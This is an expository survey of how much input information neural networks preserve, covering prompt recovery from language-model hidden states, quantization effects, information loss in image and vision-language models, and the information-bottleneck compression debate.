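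Even these searches cover very few of the possible prompts, since Gemma 3-1B has about 69 billion prompts of just two tokens. The tests show that collisions are absent or very rare among ordinary texts, but they don't establish that every possible prompt has its own state.

### Recovering the prompt token by token

Nikolaou and colleagues turn injectivity into a recovery algorithm called SIPIT. It requires the model's weights and the states at every position of the prompt in one layer, not only the last. Since each state depends only on the tokens up to its own position, SIPIT can recover the prompt from left to right:

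1. Start with an empty prefix.
2. Append a candidate token to the prefix and compute the model's state at that position.
3. Compare this state with the observed one. If they match, keep the token. Otherwise, try another candidate.
4. Repeat for the next position until the prompt is complete.

Suppose the vocabulary is "a", "b" and "c", and the prompt is "a b". SIPIT computes the state for each possible first token, and only "a" matches the observed state at the first position. It then tries "a a", "a b" and "a c", and only "a b" matches at the second position. Injectivity guarantees a single match at each step.

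This makes the search far shorter than testing whole prompts. GPT-2 Small has about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, but SIPIT needs at most about a million comparisons, 50,257 for each position. It usually needs far fewer because it uses the gradient of the mismatch to choose which candidates to try first.

On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's states, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Ten of the prompts were random token sequences, so the method does not depend on the text making sense. Trying candidates in random order also recovered every prompt, but took 65 minutes on average. An earlier gradient method that searches for a whole prompt at once took 102 minutes and recovered none.

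SIPIT also tolerates small errors in the observed states. If each error is less than half the smallest distance between the states of competing tokens, the correct token is still the closest match.

### Distinct states and recoverable prompts

The last-token state identifies the prompt in principle, because exactly one prompt produces it, but finding that prompt can still be impractical. SIPIT needs the first token's state to start, and trying all 10⁹⁴ prompts is impossible. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last state to future work. Bell's attacker chose from a list of candidates, and a decoder without such a list never recovered a prompt exactly from a single state.

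When the states at all positions are available, recovery also depends on the algorithm. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) tested a different method on GPT-2 Small's last layer, using 10-token prompts. The method adjusts a continuous vector until it nearly reproduces the observed state, then looks for a real token close to that vector. It recovered 66.9% of 450 prompts exactly with up to 1,000 adjustments and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, and 97.5% of 200 prompts with up to 2,000 adjustments and 10,000 candidates. In the paper's comparison, SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts and took 0.65 seconds per token, compared with 31 seconds for the more accurate version of the paper's method.

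The states identify the prompt, so the failures came from the search and not from missing information. Most involved common tokens such as "the", "and" and commas. Many other tokens have embeddings similar to these, so a slightly inaccurate vector leads to the wrong token. Names, digits and technical terms, which are often the words that matter most for privacy, have embeddings further from their neighbours, and the method recovered them more reliably.

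An attacker can also tell when the method has failed, even without the original text. Słowikowski and Majewski fed the recovered tokens back into the model and added up the mismatch between the resulting states and the observed ones. By the end of the prompt, the total was about ten orders of magnitude larger for wrong recoveries than for exact ones.

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that stored hidden states should fall under the same data-protection rules as the prompts that produced them. The experiments support this most strongly for systems that store the states at every position.

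The model's written response may not be enough to recover the prompt, because producing the response from the states can discard information they contain. For example, "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Name Australia's capital" produce different states, but the answer to both may be "Canberra". No algorithm could then determine from the answer which prompt the user typed.

A response can still reveal a lot about its prompt. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict text backwards, using sequences generated by the target model, and then fine-tuned it on 400 prompts and their responses. Given only the response to a new prompt, it recovered the exact prompt about 65% of the time for Qwen3-0.6B Chat and 17% for Llama-2 7B Chat. The backward model used Qwen's vocabulary, which may explain part of the gap, so the figures do not show that Llama's responses contain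 less information about their prompts.

The model's full list of next-token probabilities reveals more about the prompt than the chosen token does. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how a small change to the proof extends injectivity from the last-token state to these probabilities.

### Rounding weights and rounding states

Computers round real numbers, which can make distinct states identical. Von Strauss tested this with texts from film reviews and web pages, using Llama-3 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. At the models' usual 16-bit precision, no two prompts had identical last-token states at any layer. Rounding each activation to 8 bits also produced no collisions. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

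Nikolaou and colleagues, by contrast, found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights. In the three models they compared across precisions, the smallest distance between last-layer states was 1.5 to 5.2 times as large with 4-bit or 8-bit weights as with 32-bit weights. SIPIT also recovered all 50 test prompts from 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of rounding. Rounding the weights replaces one feature map with another, but the new map can still output finely spaced activations. In the toy model, rounding w₁ = 0.52 and w₂ = 0.31 to 0.5 and 0.3 changes the outputs but keeps all four distinct. Rounding the activations adds a step after the feature map that merges any states that round to the same values. If the toy model's outputs were rounded to the nearest whole number, prompts 10 and 11 would both give 1.

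Von Strauss derives a rule for when rounding the states is safe. Let m be the smallest distance between any two states. If rounding moves every state by less than m/2, no two states can meet. Rounding to multiples of δ moves each of the d activations by at most δ/2, so it moves the whole state by at most √d × δ/2. There are therefore no collisions if

δ < m/√d.

In the experiment, the rounding levels were evenly spaced between −R and R, where R was the largest activation in the layer. Llama-3.1-8B has d = 4,096, so the rule guarantees that distinct states stay distinct if R is below about 2m at 8 bits, or about m/8 at 4 bits. Von Strauss estimated that R exceeded the 4-bit limit in the deeper layers, where the collisions appeared. This is a rough estimate, because it used a low percentile of the distances between states instead of the true minimum, m. States can also remain distinct when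 R is above the limit, because the rule is sufficient but not necessary.

At 4 bits, a single very large activation widens the spacing for all the others, so many of them round to zero. The collisions were not caused by a shortage of possible values, since 4,096 activations at 4 bits each give a state 16,384 bits, and telling 100,000 prompts apart requires only 17. Von Strauss notes that a separate scale for each activation, or a range that ignores extreme values, could reduce the damage.

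### Do longer prompts become harder to tell apart?

Von Strauss also compared prompts of 16 to 512 tokens. In the hardest cases, the distance between two states divided by the number of tokens that differ tended to fall as prompts grew longer. This suggests that changing one token moves the state less in a long prompt, but part of the fall comes from the measure itself. Two unrelated 512-token texts differ in many more places than two 16-token texts, so the ratio falls even if the states are equally far apart. The smallest distances, relative to the length of the vectors, were roughly stable. Nikolaou and colleagues likewise found that in GPT-2 Small the smallest distance rose over short lengths and then levelled off.

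Ordinary texts may not include the prompts that are hardest to tell apart, though. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove that certain prompts become harder to distinguish as they grow. They compare a sequence with the same sequence after its last token is repeated once more. If the influence of position fades with distance, the last-token states of the two become arbitrarily close as the sequences get longer.

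Rounding can erase differences between prompts because attention computes weighted averages. Suppose one attention head gives equal weight to every token in a sequence of one 0 followed by fifty 1s. The average is 50/51 ≈ 0.9804. With one more 1, it is 51/52 ≈ 0.9808. These averages differ in exact arithmetic, as they would at any length. But bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, has a spacing of about 0.0039 just below 1, so both round to 0.98046875.

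Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B by asking it to count the 1s in a sequence. At about 50 digits, adding another 1 changed the last-token state by an amount near the limit of the computer's precision. The effect appeared later when the digits varied. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

This shows that rounding may erase the difference between the states of quite short prompts if the prompts are repetitive enough. The result is consistent with the injectivity theorem, which allows states to be extremely close, and with the collision tests, whose prompts came from ordinary text and code, where long runs of one digit are rare.

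Barbero and colleagues also prompted Gemini 1.5, a 2024 model, for the last digit of a string of 1s that ended in 0. By about 300 digits, the model had begun to answer "one". It did better when the 0 came first. They attribute the difference to early tokens having many routes to the final state, through all the positions after them, while the last token has only its own position. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that because models write long answers one token at a time, a defect in the last-token state can affect every token of the answer.

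### How many prompts can one state distinguish?

Finite precision also sets a limit that no choice of weights can avoid. A state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, so it can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, there are 128,256ⁿ possible prompts of n tokens. Choosing one token takes log₂ 128,256 ≈ 16.97 bits, so the longest length at which every prompt could have its own state is

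65,536 / 16.97 ≈ 3,862 tokens.

Beyond this length, there are more prompts than states, so some prompts must share a state. At 10,000 tokens, there are about 2¹⁰⁴¹⁵¹ prompts for each possible state. These figures apply to Llama-3.1-8B, whose context window of about 128,000 tokens is far above the limit.

The theorem avoids this limit because it assumes real numbers, which have unlimited precision, so even one number could take a different value for each prompt. A computer rounds these numbers, and by the count, rounding must give some long prompts the same state at a single position. The limit doesn't apply to a layer's states at all positions together, which have 65,536 bits per token, far more than the 17 each token needs.

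A state could hold longer stretches of natural text than of arbitrary tokens, because natural text is predictable. After "The capital of Australia", the next word is much more likely to be "is" than a random token. If each token adds on average h bits that the earlier tokens do not determine, about 2^(hn) texts of n tokens account for nearly all the probability. A state with 65,536 bits could then distinguish almost all the texts likely to occur up to a length of about 65,536/h tokens, or 16,384 tokens if h = 4. Improbable texts would still collide, and a model would have to use its available values very efficiently to approach this limit.

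Predictability has a similar effect on how much text an input vector can hold. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) kept a model's weights fixed and adjusted one input vector until the model reproduced a chosen text from it. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough for up to 1,568 tokens from books but only 792 tokens of random words, at an accuracy of at least 99%. The total uncertainty that the vector removed differed by no more than about 7% between the two cases, so the capacity depended on how unpredictable the text was, not on its length.

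The experiment found these vectors by running a separate search for each text, whereas a last-token state comes from running the model on a prompt. The results therefore show how much text a vector can make the model write, but not how much of a prompt the model's own states preserve.

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, use a counting argument to limit the length of text that several input vectors can specify. The number of distinguishable inputs grows exponentially with the number of vectors, so this length grows at most in proportion to the number of vectors. In seven models, the measured length gained per added vector was about 8 to 20 times smaller than the basic bound allows. Natural text could again be reproduced at greater lengths than random tokens.

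Meyer and colleagues also trained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens, then tested them on longer ones. Accuracy stayed near 100% on short strings and dropped abruptly beyond a length that varied between models. The researchers connect this drop to a limit on the sequences a transformer can produce. But the models were trained only on short strings, so they may instead have generalised poorly to new lengths. While copying, a model can still attend to the states at all the prompt's positions, which together can hold far more information than the string contains.

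## Where do networks discard information about images?

An image classifier must assign the same label to many different photographs, and several standard operations can give different images the same representation before the network outputs a label. In a language model, by contrast, two different prompts almost never produce the same internal state.

Many image networks are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter outputs one number at each position. The grid of numbers from one filter is called a channel, and each filter in the next layer takes all the channels as input.

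### Operations that can merge images

A ReLU replaces every negative number with 0, so −1 and −5 give the same output. Adding a second unit with the opposite weight preserves the lost information, because ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) together determine x. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari et al., 2020) proves that a ReLU layer needs at least twice as many outputs as inputs to keep all possible inputs distinct. In large layers with random, normally distributed weights, 3.3 times as many outputs as inputs are too few, while 10.5 times as many are enough. A layer with a strictly increasing activation function, such as tanh, keeps inputs distinct whenever its weight matrix does, so it does not need twice as many outputs.

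Real images are a small part of all possible inputs, so a layer can fail this test and still keep them distinct. Whether a ReLU layer's output determines its input also varies from image to image, because each active unit gives a linear equation in the pixels, while an inactive unit gives only an inequality. In *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018) trained a network with 3,500 first-layer units on MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels. An image that activated at least 784 units could be assumed to have unique features, while one that activated fewer than 723 shared its features with an unbounded set of inputs. In a network with only 100 first-layer units, they altered an image of a 3 to look like a 4 or a 6 without changing any feature. This shows that a layer can give different digits the same features, but the altered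 images are artificial, so it doesn't show that any two MNIST images share features.

Pooling replaces each block of neighbouring values with a single value. Given a block containing 1, 4, 2 and 3, max-pooling outputs 4, as it would for any other block whose largest value is 4. Average pooling outputs 2.5, however the four values are arranged. A filter with a stride of 2 moves two positions at a time in each direction, so a 1×1 filter never reads three quarters of the positions.

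Narrow layers, which have fewer outputs than inputs, lose little information if the inputs vary in only a few directions and a lot if they vary in many. Some vision-language models, which answer questions about images, have a narrow layer between the image encoder and the language model. In Idefics2, this layer turns 576 vectors of 1,152 numbers into 64 vectors of 4,096, reducing the total from 663,552 numbers to 262,144. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recover the original vectors from the layer's output. The average error on one set of photographs was 0.80 for Idefics2 and 0.09 for LLaVA, whose connecting layer keeps all 576 vectors and widens them. LLaVA also answered less accurately when the error was high in the part of the image that contained the answer. But Li and colleagues could not tell whether the connecting layers had lost the information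 or the recovery networks had failed to learn the inverse.

A residual block can map different inputs to the same output, even though it adds its input to what its layers compute. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) gives the example of a block that computes x + 2 ReLU(−x), which equals |x|, so x and −x produce the same output.

### Networks that keep everything until the last step

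A network that sorts images into 1,000 classes must merge different images at the label, which conveys at most 9.97 bits. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) showed in *i-RevNet* that the network doesn't have to merge them any earlier. At the time, many researchers believed that deep networks classify images well because they progressively discard irrelevant detail.

An i-RevNet splits its features into two halves, a and b. Leaving out some rearrangement of positions, each block computes

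new a = b,  new b = a + F(b),

where F is a small network that may contain ReLUs and need not be injective. Anyone who has the output can read b directly, compute F(b) and subtract it to get a. For example, if a = 5, b = 3 and F(3) = 2, the block outputs 3 and 7. The 3 gives back b, and 7 − F(3) = 5 gives back a.

Jacobsen and colleagues also replaced pooling and strides with a reversible step that moves the four values in each 2 × 2 block of a channel into four separate channels at a single position. This lowers the spatial resolution without discarding any values.

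They trained two versions on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

| Network | Parameters | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, not reversible | 26 million | 24.7% |
| i-RevNet, widened at the start | 181 million | 24.7% |
| i-RevNet, constant size | 29 million | 26.7% |

The reversible design therefore either used many more parameters or had an error rate two percentage points higher, though Jacobsen and colleagues did little tuning. Running the constant-size network backwards from its last convolutional layer reproduced the test images with a relative error of about 3 × 10⁻⁶. The network loses information only in its final steps, which average over positions, apply a ReLU and calculate 1,000 class scores. Up to that point, the data processing inequality holds with equality at every layer. This follows from the architecture and does not depend on any estimate of mutual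 information.

The network still responds unevenly to different changes in an image. Around a typical image, 1,000 of the roughly 150,000 directions of change accounted for 80% of the total squared response, and 10,000 accounted for 97%. Changes in the other directions barely changed the features. The exact inverse can recover these changes because the features are stored precisely, but a small error in the features could cause a large error in the reconstructed image.

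A reversible network can also preserve details that its classifier never uses. The 2018 paper *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* describes a reversible network in which one can change the content of an image without changing any of the final classifier's inputs.

### How much of a patch survives a layer?

Ordinary convolutional networks have no such guarantee. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured what each layer loses in nine of them, all trained on ImageNet. They worked with patches, the blocks of input that a layer's filters read at one position. For each layer, they computed the output for a patch and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the patch from it. They fitted the decoder on 40,000 images and scored it on 8,000 others, with one patch per image. The score is the share of variance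 recovered:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the patches).

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average patch scores 0.

Spiridonov and colleagues compared the layers whose filters are wider than one pixel. In seven networks (AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet50, GoogLeNet, SqueezeNet and DenseNet121), the first such layer scored about 1.0 and the last only 0.1 to 0.4. The two exceptions were MobileNetV2, where the score fell only from 0.99 to 0.66, and EfficientNet-B0, where it rose from 0.49 in the second-to-last such layer to 0.79 in the last.

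That rise does not violate the data processing inequality, because each score compares a layer with its own input, not with the original image. A score of 0.3 in the last layer means the decoder recovered 30% of the variance in the features that reached that layer.

The best predictor of the score was what Spiridonov and colleagues call effective compression. They count how many directions account for 98% of the variance in a layer's input patches, then divide by the number of output channels. Four layers of ResNet50 show why the variance matters. All four turn patches of 1,152 numbers into 128 outputs, but their scores differ widely:

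| Layer | Effective compression | Share of variance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| Second | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| Third | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| Fourth | 7.6 | 0.38 |

The second layer's patches vary in about half as many directions as the others, so 128 outputs capture more of them. The rank correlation between effective compression and the score ranged from −0.55 in GoogLeNet to −0.91. AlexNet had too few layers for this analysis. Depth only weakly predicted the score in ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, where wide and narrow layers alternate. Layers with an effective compression below 1 scored close to 1 at any depth.

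To measure how much of the loss came from training, Spiridonov and colleagues gave each layer random weights in turn and left its input patches unchanged. They added four networks trained on the smaller CIFAR image sets, for a total of 13. Trained weights recovered less than random ones in ten networks, but the average differences were small, from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. They consider differences below about 0.01, found in four of the networks, too small to interpret. A layer's own training therefore explains little of the fall with depth.

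A small average difference can result from larger effects that cancel out. Copying the directions that the trained filters respond to onto a random layer raised the score in 11 of the 13 networks. Copying how unevenly the filters weight those directions lowered it in all 13, and so did copying how often each unit is active. In ResNet50 these three effects were +0.035, −0.021 and −0.022, while the overall difference was −0.003.

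How the earlier layers were trained also matters, because it shapes the patches. The last layer of VGG16 scored 0.98 when the network was trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 0.75 when it was trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. For ResNet18, the scores were 0.93 and 0.49. Averaged over all layers, the gap between the two datasets was almost the same with random weights, which suggests that the gap comes from the features entering each layer.

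The scores are lower bounds on what a better decoder could recover. Adding a nonlinear part to the decoder and widening it kept improving the reconstructions in layers with strong compression. Even with the best possible decoder, R² would not measure information in bits, because it gives more weight to directions with high variance. If a patch consists of two independent numbers with variances 99 and 1, keeping only the first gives a score of 0.99, while keeping only the second gives 0.01.

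The two measures can rank layers in opposite orders. Spiridonov and colleagues calculated both exactly for simplified versions of four ResNet18 layers, with normally distributed patches and noisy outputs. In two of the layers, the trained filters preserved less information about the patches than random filters did, but allowed better reconstructions when the noise was low.

### From one patch to the whole image

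Information missing from the output for one patch may be present in the outputs for its neighbours. Suppose a layer adds a 0 to the start of a row of numbers and outputs the sum of each neighbouring pair. For the row 2, 5, 1 it outputs 2, 7 and 6. The 7 alone could come from 2 and 5 or from 3 and 4. But the three outputs together determine the row, because the first number is 2, the second is 7 − 2 = 5, and the third is 6 − 5 = 1.

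The patches in a convolutional layer overlap in the same way. The ResNet50 layers in the table reduce each patch from 1,152 numbers to 128, but each input number can belong to nine patches. With a stride of 1, such a layer receives and outputs 128 numbers at each position, so its output is as large as its input. The ninefold reduction therefore applies only to a single patch, though the layer's ReLUs may still map different inputs to the same output.

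Experiments that use a layer's whole output recover a lot of detail. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, searched for images that would reproduce a layer's features. In the lower and middle layers of VGG19, the recovered images had a correlation above 0.9 with the original images, even when added noise reduced the features' correlation with the original features to 0.3. Recovery was worse from late layers.

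Some encoders preserve detail even in their final features. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to rebuild images from the features of three frozen encoders. The reconstructions from DINOv2, SigLIP2 and MAE scored 0.49, 0.53 and 0.16 on a measure where lower is better, compared with 0.62 for SD-VAE, a widely used network trained to reconstruct images. These encoders have large outputs. MAE, for example, outputs 256 vectors of 768 numbers, as many numbers as a 256 × 256 colour image contains. However, the measure compares the overall statistics of the original and rebuilt collections, so a decoder can score well even if it invents some details.

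*Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) reports that combining an encoder's last few layers improves reconstructions. This is consistent with the inequality, because the earlier layers may hold details that the last layer has lost.

Even an ImageNet classifier's 1,000 class scores contain much more information about an image than its class. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021), Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues trained a network to generate images from these scores. The generated images generally matched the originals in colour, texture and background, but did not reliably show which way an object faced, exactly where it was or how many objects there were. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that the classifiers lost direction and position because their training included mirrored and shifted copies of the images.

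### From hidden state to answer

In a vision-language model, the last steps form a simple chain. The final hidden state at the last position determines a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A shorter list of scores is part of the full list, and the scores for "Yes" and "No" determine a one-word answer if the model always picks the higher. For any attribute Z of the image, the inequality therefore gives

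I(state; Z) ≥ I(all scores; Z) ≥ I(some scores; Z) ≥ I(answer; Z).

The answer holds at most 1 bit. The inequality does not determine at which step the rest of the information about the image is lost. Under it, the final state could contain only the answer, or every detail could survive until the model chooses a word. The step from state to scores need not lose much, because there are usually far more scores than activations.

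Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-7B and Llama-3.2-11B. They asked whether a particular object was in an image and requested a one-word reply. Some images were photographs, and others were computer-generated scenes of three to ten coloured shapes, with varying amounts of blur or noise. They then trained linear probes to predict attributes of the scene from the hidden states and from lists of scores of different lengths. For the generated scenes, the results for Qwen3-VL-8B included:

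| Attribute | Guessing | Best hidden state | 2 scores | About 36 scores | About 550 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of noise | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Colour of the object | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Shape of the object | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Size of the object | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Number of other objects (average error) | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.78 | 1.51 | 0.84 |

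The first four rows give accuracy. The hidden-state column uses whichever layer gave the best predictions, but the last layer was typically comparable.

Across the three models, probes predicted nearly all the tested attributes from the hidden states better than chance. For two attributes of the background objects, accuracy was only 0.56 to 0.67, compared with 0.50 for chance. The position of the object in the image was also hard to predict.

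The top two scores, for "Yes" and "No", contained mainly information about things that changed the answer. These included noise, which often made the models switch from "Yes" to "No". Even so, the two scores reduced the squared error in predicting the noise level by only 22–23% for the generated scenes. They contained almost no information about the object's colour and no measurable information about the attributes of the background objects.

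Longer lists of scores revealed attributes of a photograph that the question was not about. In such cases, for example, probes using the hidden states were 93–94% accurate at telling whether a person was present. Probes given only two scores did no better than chance, but those given several hundred reached 90–92%. For these attributes, most of the loss therefore came from cutting the list down to two scores, not from computing the scores.

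Some of the colour information may come from the question, which is also part of the model's input. The question "Is there a blue cylinder in the image?" includes the colour, so a probe could find "blue" without using the image. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore separated attributes mentioned in the question from those that were not. Probes predicted the mentioned attributes better, but also predicted the others well from about 20 scores.

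The probes' results did not always follow the order that the inequality requires. For photographs, Fedzechkina and colleagues also probed the scores of all variants of "yes" and "no", such as "NO". With this longer list, the probe's error in predicting how much noise covered the object rose from 0.60 to 0.71 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The longer list includes the original two scores, so it cannot hold less information, and the error rose because the probe used it less well.

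Many commercial services reveal only the 20 highest scores for each token. When Fedzechkina and colleagues hid the rest, accuracy on the object's colour fell to between 0.36 and 0.56 with the longest lists, compared with the 0.12 expected from guessing. In two tests on the generated scenes, about 100 queries were enough to train a probe that beat guessing, and performance began to level off at around 5,000.

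## Do networks compress their inputs during training?

The data processing inequality implies that I(X;T) cannot increase from one layer to the next, but it does not determine how I(X;T) at a single layer changes during training. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that I(X;T) rises and then falls, and argued that the fall is largely why deep networks do well on new data. Other researchers soon disputed both claims.

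### Fitting, then compression

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small tanh networks with layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. The inputs were the 4,096 possible 12-bit strings, all equally likely, and each input almost completely determined its binary label (I(X;Y) ≈ 0.99 bits). The labelling rule divided the inputs into 64 groups and depended only on the group. A network could therefore record only the group, discarding at least 6 of the input's 12 bits, without losing any information about the label.

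To measure information, the researchers divided each unit's range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and treated the binned activations as T. They followed 50 networks with different initial weights and training samples. For a few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. Over the thousands of epochs that followed, their information about the input fell, while their information about the label mostly kept rising. The trained layers ended very close to the information bottleneck frontier.

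Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the second phase to randomness in training. Stochastic gradient descent computes each weight change from a small random batch of examples. Early in training, different batches produced similar weight changes. After about 350 epochs, the average change was much smaller than the variation between batches, so the weights moved almost at random. They argued that this random movement spreads the weights as widely as a low training error permits, which maximises H(X|T), the information lost about the input. Because H(X) is fixed, I(X;T) must then fall.

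This account also gave a reason for using many layers. In simple diffusion, the time needed grows exponentially with the amount of compression. If compressing by Δ takes e^Δ steps, one layer that compresses by 6 needs about 403 steps, while three layers that compress by 2 each need about 22 in total. In the experiments, a network with six hidden layers had all the relevant information at its output within 400 epochs, while a network with one hidden layer still lacked some of it after 10,000.

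Compression was not always helpful, even in these experiments. When the networks trained on only 5% of the inputs, the second phase also removed information about the label. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described this as overfitting caused largely by compression.

### Saturating units

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the two phases with the original code and then replaced the tanh units with ReLUs. In the ReLU layers, the binned estimate of information about the input rose throughout training, yet the network did well on new data.

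They explained the difference with a single unit. Let the input X follow a standard normal distribution, let the unit output tanh(wX), and sort the output into 30 bins. When w = 1, the outputs spread almost evenly over the bins, and the binned output holds about 4.9 bits about X. When w = 10, about 87% of inputs land in the two outermost bins, because tanh flattens out near −1 and 1, and the information falls to about 2.0 bits. As w grows further, the information approaches 1 bit, which gives the sign of X. Weights tend to grow during training, so the binned information rises and then falls. The exact output determines X at every nonzero weight, so the true information is infinite throughout.

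A ReLU is flat on only one side. Half the inputs give an output of 0, but the outputs for the other half spread over more bins as the weight grows, so the information keeps rising.

Saxe and colleagues also tested the explanation that randomness in training causes compression. Their tanh networks compressed just as much when trained on the full dataset at every step, which removes that randomness. The shift from consistent to noisy gradients also occurred in networks that did not compress. They also objected on theoretical grounds that random movement spreads the weights over many possible training runs, while H(X|T) measures uncertainty about the input in one trained network, so maximising that spread need not maximise H(X|T).

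To separate compression from performance on new data, they compared several networks and found all four combinations:

| | Does well on new data | Overfits |
|---|---|---|
| Compresses | Tanh network on the original task | Tanh network trained on 30% of the data |
| Does not compress | ReLU network on the original task | Linear network with 100 inputs and 100 examples |

A network can learn to ignore irrelevant inputs without any fall in I(X;T), the hidden layer's total information about the input. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network with 30 inputs that affected the target and 70 that did not. The hidden layer's information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, but I(X;T) kept rising. The fall happened while the network was still learning the relevant inputs, not in a separate phase afterwards.

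### Compression without saturation

The contrast between tanh and ReLU turned out to be less sharp than these experiments suggested. In *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks*, Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues (2018) calculated information with a formula from statistical physics, which avoids binning and works for layers with hundreds of units. The formula requires weight matrices that behave like independent random ones, so the researchers wrote each as a product of three matrices, fixed the outer two at random values and trained only the diagonal one in the middle. A layer that turns 500 numbers into 1,000 then has 500 adjustable weights instead of 500,000.

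In one experiment, researchers trained two networks on lists of 500 numbers, generated from 100 hidden numbers plus noise. The target was the sign of the first hidden number. One network alternated linear layers with ReLU layers. The other replaced ReLU with hardtanh, which equals its input between −1 and 1 and is constant outside that range. Both classified more than 99% of test examples correctly. In both, every hidden layer's information about the input rose at the start of training, sometimes only briefly, and then fell. The fall was no stronger in deeper layers, and the researchers saw no clear link between its timing and performance on new data. A purely linear network trained on another task gained information about its input throughout training and also performed well.

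These results show that compression can occur in a ReLU network, at least by this measure. But the results come from synthetic data and heavily restricted weights. Gabrié and colleagues had also proved the formula only for two-layer networks with random weights. They checked it numerically in trained linear networks and assumed it also held in trained nonlinear ones.

### Clustering

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that the original tanh networks are deterministic and, for almost all weights, lose no information about their inputs. I(X;T) therefore stays at 12 bits, the input's full entropy, at every layer and epoch, so the measured rise and fall must come from the binning used to estimate it.

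To find out what the binned values had been tracking, the researchers built networks in which the true I(X;T) can change. Each hidden unit adds a little independent Gaussian noise to its output, during both training and use, which makes nearby activations hard to tell apart. Small amounts of noise barely affect performance. An image network trained on MNIST digits made about 50 errors on the validation images without noise, 51 at a noise level of 0.1, 86 at 0.2, and about 2,200 at 0.5.

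A single noisy tanh unit shows how compression arises. The unit receives one of four inputs, −3, −1, 1 or 3, and must separate the 3 from the others. Its weight starts at zero, so all four outputs overlap and carry no information about the input. As the weight grows, the outputs move apart, and if all four are distinguishable they carry 2 bits. The outputs for −3 and −1 then meet near the lower limit of tanh, leaving 1.5 bits, and the output for 1 joins them later, leaving 0.81 bits. The information falls because the outputs for inputs of the same class form a cluster that is small compared with the noise.

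If the noise is stronger, the outputs for −3, −1 and 1 are hard to tell apart from the start. The same training then only increases the information about the input, because its only visible effect is to separate the two classes. Features can therefore cluster without compression if the noise already hides the differences within each cluster.

Goldfeld and colleagues found the same link when they added noise to the network from the 2017 experiments. In the fifth layer, information about the input rose while the features spread out, and fell once they began to gather in opposite corners of their range. A linear version, which cannot saturate, also compressed because it projected the inputs onto fewer dimensions and grouped them there. A ReLU version showed almost no compression because features that spread out along the positive side offset those that gathered at zero. But a tiny network with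 leaky ReLUs, which never flatten out completely, did compress.

Goldfeld and colleagues compared generalization in two versions of the noisy tanh network. One was trained normally, and its layers compressed. The other was trained with a penalty that kept its weight matrices close to orthonormal, which prevented saturation, and it showed no lasting compression. The penalized network classified 98% of test inputs correctly, and the normally trained one 97%. The normally trained network's test loss also began to climb at around epoch 3,200, while its fourth and fifth layers were still compressing. The penalized network's test loss did not climb. This is one small task, and the penalty may have helped for reasons unrelated to information, so they conclude only that compression and generalization may not be causally related.

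Theorists have continued to look for a connection between information loss and generalization. Qi (2026), in *Conjugate Learning Theory*, derives bounds on generalization error that depend partly on how much information a model's irreversible operations lose. Such bounds do not show that ordinary training makes a model lose more information.

### How estimates mislead

Bin width can determine whether compression appears. When Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the original measurement with narrower bins, the curves flattened out at 12 bits, the true value.

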